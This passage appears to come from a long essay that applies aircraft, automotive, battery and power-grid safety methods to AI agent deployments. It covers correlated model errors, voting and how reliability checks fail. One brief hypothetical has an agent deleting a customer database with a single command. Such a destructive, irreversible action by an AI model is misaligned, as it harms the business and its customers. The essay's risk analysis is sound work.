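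Many small cracks had started along a lap joint, where rows of rivets hold two overlapping skin panels together. The worked example suggests why such cracks are so dangerous. Suppose eight neighbouring rivet holes, 25 mm apart, each have a 10 mm crack. An engineer who looked at only one crack would conclude that it had 38,000 flights left. But only 15 mm of sound metal separates each crack from the next, and that metal carries extra load. If it breaks, the eight cracks join into one 185 mm long, which is past the critical length of 160 mm.

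The FAA calls this *widespread fatigue damage*, when cracks at many places have become large and dense enough for the structure to fall below its required strength. Inspection is a poor defence because, the FAA found, the cracks are at first too small to detect reliably and then link up too fast for airlines to inspect often enough. Workers have found many of them by luck. In 2003, a mechanic preparing a 737 for painting found cracks that had joined over as much as 10 inches.

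Better inspections might have caught the damage before the accident and saved the aircraft. AeroSafety World's *There Was Blue Sky* (2011) reproduces the finding of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which gave the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect "significant disbonding and fatigue damage". The board also faulted the airline's management for poor supervision and the FAA for not properly evaluating the maintenance programme.

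Still, the FAA gradually stopped relying on inspection alone. The FAA (1998), explaining a rule change, asked when in an aircraft's life the inspection programme could no longer keep it safe, and relied partly on full-scale fatigue tests for the answer. The 2010 rule went further and required manufacturers to set a *limit of validity*, a number of flights or hours up to which they have shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond its limit unless someone produces the evidence for a longer one. An aircraft may need parts replaced or modified to reach its limit. The FAA's guidance is *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), editorially updated in July 2026.

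Some airlines and their trade association opposed the rule. They argued that no catastrophic accident since Aloha had been directly attributable to this kind of damage, and that even in Aloha it was only a contributing factor. The FAA replied that several aircraft had suffered major structural failures in flight and that many had already outlived their original design goals. The failures it listed include a DC-9 that lost cabin pressure at 25,000 feet in 2003 and three firefighting aircraft whose wings failed between 1994 and 2002. The firefighting aircraft are weaker evidence about airliners, since they were old military types doing very rough work. But the FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement in 20 years, and the savings from fewer emergency repair orders alone exceeded the rule's estimated cost.

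Manufacturers can get a type certificate before the full-scale fatigue test is over. Until the test ends, the FAA limits each aircraft in service to half the number of cycles the test airframe has accumulated. If the test airframe has been through 40,000 simulated flights, no aircraft of the type may exceed 20,000.

### Deadlines in milliseconds

Faults in a car's electronics can become dangerous before anyone could schedule an inspection. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, therefore uses the *fault-tolerant time interval*, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval.

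Suppose the motor that assists a car's steering starts to push the wrong way, and tests show that the car could leave its lane after 100 milliseconds. A controller compares two sensors every 10 milliseconds. One mismatch might be electrical noise, so the controller waits for three in a row, which takes up to 30 milliseconds, and then needs 20 more to cut the motor. The total of 50 milliseconds is well inside the deadline. If engineers make the controller wait for ten mismatches to reduce false alarms, the total rises to 120 milliseconds. The controller would still detect every such fault, but it might not cut the motor in time to keep the car in its lane.

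Cutting the motor helps only if the car is safe without it. If switching off would create a new danger, the design needs a reduced mode of operation until the driver can stop. Many agent tasks have the same problem. For example, halting an agent halfway through moving a company's files could leave both the old copy and the new one incomplete.

Aviation applies a similar principle to flight crews, but without a fixed time limit. The FAA says a warning should come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the catastrophe. The manufacturer must also verify that the crew could reasonably be expected to complete the response in time.

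### Time available and time needed

All of these methods compare the time available to intervene with the time needed. The time available ends when the failure does its worst. It starts when the failure becomes detectable, or, for a car's deadline, when the fault occurs. The time needed includes the longest possible wait for the next check, plus the time to recognise the problem and act on it. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio that works in any unit:

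| Failure | Time available | Time needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack, inspection every 12,000 flights | 38,000 flights | 12,000 flights | 3.2 |
| Steering fault, three mismatches | 100 ms | 50 ms | 2 |
| Steering fault, ten mismatches | 100 ms | 120 ms | 0.8 |
| Dead backup, check every 1,000 hours | 10 million hours, on average | 1,000 hours | 10,000 |

If the ratio is below 1, the safeguard may come too late and should get no credit for preventing the worst effect. For the crack, the ratio rounded down is the number of inspections the airline can count on.

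The figure for the dead backup is much less reassuring than it looks, because the time available lasts only until the main system fails, which happens at random. That time averages 10 million hours but could be one minute. The ratio is best inverted here, giving a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the main system will fail during any given 1,000 hours. For cracks and steering faults, where the time available is more predictable, engineers can use the shortest credible value.

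None of these rules classifies failures by this ratio, but it would be a sensible basis for growth classes. However, the ratio depends on the safeguards as well as the failure. If an operator halves the frequency of checks, the same failure moves into a worse class. A certificate that relied on the ratio would therefore have to set the check interval, as aviation maintenance requirements do.

### How agent errors grow

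Errors by AI agents can become serious within minutes. Suppose a pricing agent lists a $40 product at $4, and the shop sells ten a minute. The shop loses $360 a minute, so the loss reaches $5,000, which the owner considers critical, after about 14 minutes. If a manager reviews price changes every hour, the ratio is about 0.2. If a program compares each new price with the old one and suspends the sale within five seconds, the ratio is about 170. The loss grows linearly, not by the Paris law, but the reasoning behind crack inspections still applies because the damage starts small, is measurable, and grows at a roughly known rate.

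The owner could also increase the time available, for instance by capping sales at any new price for the first hour. A faster agent would reduce that time, so an upgrade that doubled an agent's speed could push an error's ratio below 1 without making the agent less accurate.

Other errors build up slowly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that agents' adherence to established rules and naming conventions fell from 94 per cent in the first ten sessions to 61 per cent in sessions 180 to 200. No component raised an alarm, and the failing ones reported that they were working. If the decline were linear and the operator needed at least 80 per cent adherence, the agents would fall below that level at around session 80. Testing them every 25 sessions would give the operator three chances to notice the decline before then.

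This evidence is thin. Liu works for a technology company and proposes a remedy in the same paper. Many ordinary bugs recur under identical conditions, so the argument that these failures cannot be bugs because they do so is also unconvincing. Still, agent errors may not speed up as cracks do. In Liu's data pipelines, 87 per cent of the data was still consistent at a depth of two steps, 74 per cent at three, 52 per cent at five and 24 per cent at ten. Each further step spoils roughly 15 per cent of the remaining consistent data, so the damage accumulates fastest at the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, in which disorder grows exponentially. If the pattern is real, an operator should put checks after the first few steps, whereas an inspector can check for cracks later.

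The crack model doesn't cover an error that sits unnoticed in an agent's memory. Suppose an agent saves a note that customers may return goods within 90 days, when the correct period is 30. For weeks nobody asks about returns, and the note has no effect. Then a sale ends and the agent approves a thousand invalid refunds in an afternoon. There is no growing damage to measure during those weeks, so the operator can't use a growth rate to decide when to inspect.

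Exposure time is a better guide here. The operator can compare the agent's stored notes with the official policy every set number of hours, much as a mechanic tests a backup system. Unlike a failed backup system, however, a false note can spread, because other agents may copy it into their own files. Deleting the original doesn't remove those copies, so the check has to include everything that anyone wrote after reading the note.

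Small errors can also join up, as the cracks did at Aloha. Liu describes visible failures as the sum of many deviations, each too small to trigger an existing guard. For example, if forty purchasing agents each overspend by $200 and the alert threshold is $250, every agent passes its own check, but the company is $8,000 over budget. A limit on each agent misses this, just as a calculation for a single crack does. A limit on the total would catch it, but only if someone thought to set one in advance.

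An operating limit like the one for ageing aircraft seems more promising for combinations that nobody has thought of. If a developer has tested a group of agents with persistent memory for 200 sessions, the rule of allowing half the tested length would let customers run the group for 100 sessions before clearing the memory or extending the test. The analogy is loose because metal fatigue is much better understood than changes in an agent's memory.

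Finally, some errors reach their worst effect immediately, as when an agent deletes a customer database with one command. There is no early stage to detect, so the time available is zero and no inspection interval is short enough to help. Liu's claim that no silent failure is instant, even if true, does not cover this case, because a database deletion is not silent.

Aircraft structures also face sudden damage, such as when an engine breaks apart and throws fragments into the wing. The FAA requires manufacturers to work out the largest damage of this kind and show that the remaining structure could carry the loads expected for the rest of the flight. It doesn't ask for inspections to catch this damage in progress. For the database, the equivalent safeguard would be a recent backup that the agent has no permission to delete, and a demonstration that the company could keep running on it.

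## Shared causes: when supposedly independent parts fail together

A backup protects against a failure only if the cause of that failure doesn't also disable the backup. In aviation, the FAA defines redundancy as more than one independent means of performing a function, and a *single failure* as "any failure or set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent". If one contaminated delivery of fuel would stop all three of an aircraft's fuel pumps, the three pumps provide no more protection against contaminated fuel than one would.

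The definition puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so a regulator who doubts a design doesn't have to find a shared cause. Since no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, the FAA can reject a three-channel design even if no two channels have ever failed together.

Similarly, no common cause may disable both a part and the safeguard meant to contain that part's failure. For example, a fire detector should not draw its power from a cable that runs through the area it monitors.

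### Looking for what the parts share

The FAA's guidance divides the search for shared causes into three studies. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft area by area and look for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. In a particular risk analysis, they start from an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and trace everything it would hit. In a common mode analysis, they look for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could put the same defect into parts they treat as independent in the safety calculation.

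Most of these shared causes have a plausible equivalent in a group of AI agents:

| What the parts share | Aircraft example | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Three flight computers run the same program | All agents use one language model or one set of instructions |
| Supply | One sensor feeds several systems | All agents read one database, or rent their model from one provider |
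| Location | Two hydraulic lines run through the same bay | Agents run on one server with the same passwords |
| Maintenance | A mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines | An update reaches every agent overnight |

### What a shared cause costs

Nuclear engineers introduced the *beta-factor model* in the 1970s to estimate how often redundant parts fail together. In the model, each copy of a part fails with probability p. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that make all the copies fail at once, and the rest are independent.

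Take three copies that vote, so that the system fails if at least two of them fail. If p is 10⁻³ and all failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 3 in a million.

If β is 10 per cent, all three copies fail together with probability βp, which is 10⁻⁴. Adding the independent failures gives approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² = 10⁻⁴ + 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1 in 10,000.

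A tenth of the failures has made the system about 34 times less reliable. Other values of β give:

| β | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in a million | 330 times |
| 1% | 13 in a million | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 in a million | 10 times |
| 50% | 501 in a million | 2 times |
| 100% | 1,000 in a million | None |

Adding more copies hardly helps. With five copies, independent failures would make the vote fail less than once in 100 million trials, but shared causes would still make it fail once in 10,000. Voting cannot make the system more than 1/β times as reliable as one copy, however many copies there are.

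The beta-factor model is crude because a real shared cause may disable two copies and leave the third working. β is also hard to estimate for good equipment because such equipment rarely fails.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Copies of one program share all their faults, so in the 1970s computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams separately write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

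*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the screening would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had checked thoroughly.

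The program versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson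 suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

The result started a long dispute. The main critic was Algirdas Avižienis, a co-inventor of the method and later the lead author of the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. He and his former students argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were far too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

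In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the critics' main study had tested for independence, whereas a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had tested for independence and rejected it.

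Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Their critics conjectured about what better methods would achieve but had no measurements. It remained open whether professional programmers working on large systems would do better, and Knight and Leveson limited their claims to their own application.

Voting still reduced failures in their results. They reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. Their failure counts imply that the factor would have been more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the measured reduction corresponds to a β of about 6 per cent.

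One of the critics also objected to how the experiment counted failures. The critic argued that only identical errors produce a wrong output, because if two versions fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and can stop. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has also failed. Whether that failure is dangerous depends on whether the system can stop safely. A Swedish railway system runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red when they disagree. Stopping is not a safe option for an interceptor, because it provides no protection if it doesn't launch.

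### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, the language used in 1986, the count was 419, compared with about 3 expected.

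One geometric mistake caused most of the failures. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless call voting useful, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protected well against a mistake that only one program made but hardly helped with the mistake that many shared.

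### Giving the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models generally, comparing more than 350 of them. For each pair of models, it measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both answered wrongly. Leaving out the correct answers matters because two good models agree on those anyway.

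The study's best-known figure comes from 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced 33 per cent agreement. A separate set of 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Those models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. The models answered separately, so they were not conforming to one another in a discussion.

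Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong" and found that some near-unanimous answers came from flaws in the test. But the reason models agree on a wrong answer makes little difference to a company that relies on their vote.

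The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a β, because it leaves out how often both are wrong. Suppose two agents each get 10 per cent of invoices wrong, and a program pays whenever they agree. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong answers, the program would make a wrong payment on about 0.3 per cent of invoices. If instead each agent were wrong half the time when the other was wrong, and 60 per cent of these joint errors matched, it would make a wrong payment on 3 per cent of invoices, nine times as many.

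In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but a majority vote does not show which one. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would reach about 98 per cent by voting.

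Different companies can also make the same judgements when they rely on language models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. With randomly chosen models, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20 per cent may include correct rejections. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low can't count on another firm's model to rank them higher.

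### Fifty agents or one component?

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that runs its loop, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. A company may have fifty agents with different tools and instructions that all use the same model. If that model reads the date 03/04 as 3 April when a supplier means 4 March, the agent that schedules payments and the agent that checks the schedule are both likely to get the date wrong.

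Under the aviation definition, the two agents would then count as one component, at least for failures that start in the model. But an expired password that stops one agent does not affect a second agent with its own login. An analyst would therefore have to assess independence separately for each failure mode. The shared model would also need its own row in the worksheet, with every agent that uses it listed under the effects.

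Shared causes matter most when one agent checks another. Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may miss an error for the same reason the agent made it.

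It might seem that fifty agents must at least be better than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula that shows why the number can mislead. If N agents are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the share that are right is

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of 0 means the agents are right or wrong independently, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Dividing N by the bracket gives the number of independent agents that would have the same variance. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than two.

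*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate from a related model, in which each language model has a hidden score that determines whether it errs. If each language model is right 90 per cent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 3.5 per cent of the time.

Treating all the agents as one component is too harsh for some purposes. Model outputs are partly random, so two copies don't always make the same mistake, and voting can remove errors that only one copy makes. A certifier could reasonably give a group of agents partial credit in a reliability calculation, but not accept the group as meeting the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

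Such credit would need evidence, and agents fail often enough to provide it. Suppose two agents each fail one task in 100. Over 100,000 tasks, independence predicts about 10 joint failures, while a β of 10 per cent predicts about 108. A developer could easily tell these apart. The method doesn't work for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it either.

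### Different prompts, tools and models

A developer might object that fifty agents don't have to be identical. They could have different instructions, different tools and models from competing companies, and their failures might then be independent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested several of these remedies. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers simulated votes among three solutions and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have given:

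| What the three solutions had in common | Share of the possible gain when the same | Share when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most but still achieved less than half of the possible gain, and changing the prompt barely helped. The most complementary pair of models reached 59 per cent, and no combination beat the best single model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a safety engineer would most want a second opinion.

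The evidence on tools is less clear. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 65 per cent of comparable pairs from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different tools. But most of the tools ran their own vendor's models, so even this small difference may come from the models rather than the tools.

Choosing models for their differences works better than mixing them at random. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.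 Fewer wrong answers are worth the extra unanswered questions if those questions go to a person.

It is unclear whether better models will reduce shared failures. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar. The first study measured how often models gave the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, and the second measured how often their programs failed the same tests. Accurate models may also get only the most misleading questions wrong, which would raise their agreement in the multiple-choice tests. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so an applicant would have to measure how often the models in its deployment fail together.

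Using models from different companies does not ensure that they fail independently. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. This pair would have met a certification requirement for models from two suppliers.

A check that uses no language model is more likely to be independent of the AI agent it checks. An ordinary program can compare each payment with the purchase order and block any that exceeds it, even if the agent has misread the order. But the agent and the program still rely on the same purchase order, so if someone entered the wrong amount there, both will accept it.

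## Spread and reach: how containment is tested and extent is ranked

Two parts with nothing in common can still fail one after the other if the first damages the second. If an aircraft tyre bursts and a strip of rubber cuts a hydraulic line, the aircraft loses both, even though the two failures had no shared cause. An engineer who claims that a failure will stay where it started therefore has to account for everything the failure could affect. The engineer can separate the parts, trace the effects on paper, or start the failure on purpose and see how far it spreads.

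### Barriers and limits

The FAA's list of fail-safe design techniques includes isolation and segregation, which aim to keep the failure of one part from causing the failure of another. In ordinary engineering use, segregation means putting distance or a wall between two parts, and isolation means controlling a connection they still need, as a fuse does. Two other techniques on the list allow a failure to have some effect outside the failed part. A *designed failure effect limit* caps the damage, and a *designed failure path* directs it somewhere harmless, as when a panel blows out so that an explosion doesn't bring down a wall. The FAA says one technique is seldom enough by itself.

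A good limit on a failure's effects can replace a lot of analysis. Under a separate rule for aircraft brakes, no single failure in the brake system may more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA exempts those failures from its general safety analysis because the limit is safe enough in any circumstances, and the circumstances vary too much to calculate an outcome or a frequency. But the exemption covers only the effect on stopping distance. If a broken hydraulic line in the brakes also affects the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the aircraft on the ground, the manufacturer has to do the full analysis.

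A similar limit would work for an AI agent that pays invoices from an account never holding more than $5,000. Its payment mistakes can't cost more than that before someone refills the account, so nobody has to list them. That reasoning fails if the agent can also sign contracts, since those can create larger debts.

### Following a failure from system to system

Civil aviation now has a formal method, *cascading effects analysis*, for tracing damage that spreads sideways, which has no column of its own in the FMEA worksheet. ARP4761A, the industry's safety assessment guidelines, replaced a 1996 edition in December 2023. It added the method, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. The companion guidelines for aircraft development, ARP4754B, came out at the same time, and *Release of ARP4754B* (Balashova, 2024) lists the method among the additions.

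The analyst chooses a starting failure and finds every system that receives something from the failed item, such as power, cooling or data. The analyst then works out how each of those systems would react, how the systems that depend on them would react in turn, and continues until no further system changes its behaviour. Finally, the analyst classifies the combined effect on the aircraft.

Suppose a failed power supply stops a cooling fan. Twenty minutes later, the computer it cooled overheats and stops sending airspeed data. Without that data, the autopilot disconnects and the stall warning switches off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand without the warning. An analyst who stopped at the loss of the fan would probably record the failure as minor.

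Particular risk analysis already covered some cascades. AFuzion's *ARP4761A Introduction* describes it as a search for simultaneous or cascading effects that might violate independence. But this analysis starts from an outside event, whereas the fan example starts with an ordinary failure inside a system.

The analyst has to know how each system will react to a bad input. The analyst can usually know this for an autopilot, because its designers specified what it does when it loses airspeed data. The list of connections between systems also has to be complete. If nobody recorded that the fan cools the computer, the analysis will stop at the fan and understate how far the failure spreads.

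### Two programs on one chip

Carmakers often run several programs on one computer. Suppose the program that shows the parking camera's image shares a computer with the one that controls the brakes. The brakes need ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, while the camera display needs only quality management. The developer may build each program to its own level only after showing *freedom from interference*, which ISO 26262 defines as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Without that evidence, the developer has to build the camera program to ASIL D as well, at great expense.

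The standard groups the ways in which one program can disturb another under three headings, and each has well-known barriers:

| Route | Example of interference | Typical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The camera program gets stuck in a loop, and the brake program doesn't run | Fixed time slots, and a watchdog timer that restarts a stuck program |
| Memory | The camera program overwrites a number that the brake program uses | Hardware that blocks writes outside a program's own memory |
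| Messages | The camera program sends the brake program a damaged, late or repeated message | Checksums, sequence numbers and time-outs |

A tester can check these barriers directly. For example, they can change the camera program to write into the brake program's memory and confirm that the hardware blocks the write. Anyone with the same chip can repeat the test.

In ISO 26262, "independence" is a stronger claim than freedom from interference because it also excludes common-cause failures. Two programs that never exchange anything but contain the same bug are free from interference without being independent. The same could be true of two AI agents built on one model, even if they never communicated.

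The barriers for messages also don't catch false content, which matters a lot for AI agents. A checksum shows only that a message arrived as the sender wrote it. If a program reports 40 km/h when the car is doing 80, the message passes every check in the table. Car engineers deal with this separately, for instance by comparing the reported speed with the speed of each wheel.

### Setting a battery on fire

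A large battery installation may contain many thousands of lithium-ion cells. If one overheats badly enough, it enters *thermal runaway*, in which it produces heat faster than it can shed, releases flammable gas and often burns. UL 9540A, the national standard in both the United States and Canada, is the usual test of whether thermal runaway spreads.

UL Solutions' *UL9540A 2025 updates* defines propagation as the release of energy from one or more cells that sends other cells into runaway "without additional initiating mechanism(s)". The last condition matters because a tester usually starts the first runaway with a heater. If the heater also warmed the neighbouring cells, the tester could not tell whether the heater or the first cell had set them off.

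The first five editions of the standard, published from 2017 to 2025, work outwards from the cell in four stages:

| Level | What the testers trigger | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Runaway in a single cell | How the runaway develops, which gases come out and whether they burn |
| Module (a block of cells) | Runaway in enough cells to make at least one more follow | Spread from cell to cell, release of heat and gas, danger of ignition |
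| Unit (typically a rack of modules) | The same start, inside the unit | Spread from module to module |
| Installation, if the unit results call for it | The same start, with the site's fire protection in place | Whether the protection works, and whether gas explodes or the fire restarts |

The cell test also establishes how to start a runaway in that type of cell, so the later stages can use the same starting fault. *UL 9540A Installation Level Tests with Outdoor Lithium-ion Energy Storage System Mockups* (Barowy, Klieger and colleagues, 2021) puts this method first among the cell-level results.

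In the module test, unusually, the testers make sure that the failure spreads. According to the American Clean Power Association's *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), they find out how many cells they must drive into thermal runaway before a neighbouring cell follows. If one cell burns out alone, they start again with more. This shows how large a fault the module can contain, and the unit test then begins with a fault that has already got past the first barrier.

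UL 9540A mainly produces data, and the installation codes determine which results are acceptable. The most important of these codes is NFPA 855, the US fire protection standard for stationary batteries. According to UL Solutions' *UL 9540A Test Method for Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)*, the test is for systems whose design or installation exceeds the limits in the codes. Early editions of NFPA 855, for example, normally limited each group of batteries to 50 kilowatt-hours, with three feet between groups. A manufacturer with good test results could ask the local authority to approve larger groups or smaller gaps. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *ANSI/CAN/UL 9540A:2025* (2025), the results also support the manufacturer's instructions on separation between units and determine what fire and explosion protection an installation needs.

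### When the test starts with the wrong fault

Some batteries caught fire despite favourable UL 9540A results, and the American Clean Power Association, an industry group, gives this as the main reason for a new test. UL 9540A begins with an internal fault in a cell, which is very rare. The association cites a 2012 estimate from Sandia National Laboratories of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 40 million cells, and a more recent figure of 1 in 1 billion from the manufacturer CATL. At these rates, the chance of even one such fault in a site with 100,000 cells would be between about 0.01 and 1 per cent.

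In 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute examined battery fires with known causes and found that most began in components outside the cells and modules. In many cases, rainwater had got in or coolant had leaked, and the resulting electrical arcs damaged several cells at once. The first five editions of the test did not cover this. The batteries may have contained the fault used in the test, but that fault was only one way for a fire to begin.

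The sixth edition, which UL published in March 2026, makes the test largely independent of how the fire starts. Testers set one whole enclosure alight, with a propane burner if necessary, and let most of the cells, plastics and other fuel inside it burn. According to UL Solutions, the test assumes an explosion has already happened. Other enclosures stand around the burning one at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends, with sensors to detect runaway or dangerous temperatures. The system passes only if the fire does not send a neighbouring enclosure into runaway. An engineer then checks that the result would hold in the winds expected at the site. The cell and module tests remain mandatory, but most lithium-ion systems no longer need the unit test.

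Under the old test, a good result meant that a fire would stay within part of an enclosure. A pass under the new test, in the sixth edition, means that a fire can destroy a whole enclosure without destroying the one next to it. This is a weaker claim about the first enclosure but a much stronger one about the site. In a similar test for AI agents, testers would assume that everything one team of agents writes is wrong and check whether the team that receives its work still does its own job safely.

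The American Clean Power Association also notes that the UL procedure requires mainly temperature readings. A site may need to know how toxic the smoke is, or how much heat would reach a nearby oil-filled transformer, but those measurements are optional. A battery could therefore pass even if its smoke would endanger people nearby. NFPA 855 requires information about the emissions, which the UL test may not provide.

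Two batteries with UL 9540A reports from 2026 may have been through very different tests. ANSI (2025) marks the fifth edition, dated 12 March 2025, as "Historical", but UL Solutions offers tests to both the fifth and sixth editions so that customers can choose which suits their project. A buyer therefore has to ask which edition the laboratory used. The term "large-scale fire testing" does not identify the edition, because the first edition of NFPA 855 used it for the older test.

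### Removing equipment from a simulated grid

Grid planners use simulations to see where an outage would stop, because they can't black out a state to find out. NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1) sets out how planners must run these simulations. They must assess the grid every year, at both peak and lower demand, and vary their assumptions to see whether the results hold.

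The standard lists the equipment that planners have to remove. It also specifies when they may rely on disconnecting customers whose own supply line is still working:

| Category | What the planner removes | May other customers lose power? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, circuit, transformer or similar item | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | One line section, or the equipment lost to a fault in a substation's busbar or circuit breaker | Mostly not above 300 kilovolts; mostly yes at lower voltages |
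| P3 | A generator and then, after adjustments, one more item | No, with a narrow exception |
| P4 | A faulty item, plus everything lost because a circuit breaker sticks | Mostly not above 300 kilovolts; yes at lower voltages |
| P5 | A faulty item, plus everything lost because part of its protection system fails | Not above 300 kilovolts; yes at lower voltages |
| P6 | Two items other than generators, with time for adjustments in between | Yes |
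| P7 | Two neighbouring circuits on the same towers, or a two-pole direct-current line | Yes |

Circuit breakers are the grid's main barrier against spread. P4 and P5 cover failures of a breaker or the equipment that controls it. P7 covers the loss of two circuits from a shared cause, such as a fallen tower that carried both. The permitted reach depends partly on the starting fault, so nobody should notice a failure in P1, but a failure in P7 may leave a town without power.

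After removing the equipment, the planner simulates everything that automatic protection would then disconnect if operators did not intervene. Generators trip if the voltage falls too low for them, and lines trip if they carry more current than their protection allows.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and a protection system disconnects any line that carries more than 100 megawatts. If the city uses 180 megawatts, each line carries 60. Losing one line leaves 90 on each of the others, so the outage stops there. If the city uses 240 megawatts, each line carries 80, still under the limit, but losing one puts 120 on each of the other two. Both then disconnect, and a single fault has blacked out the city.

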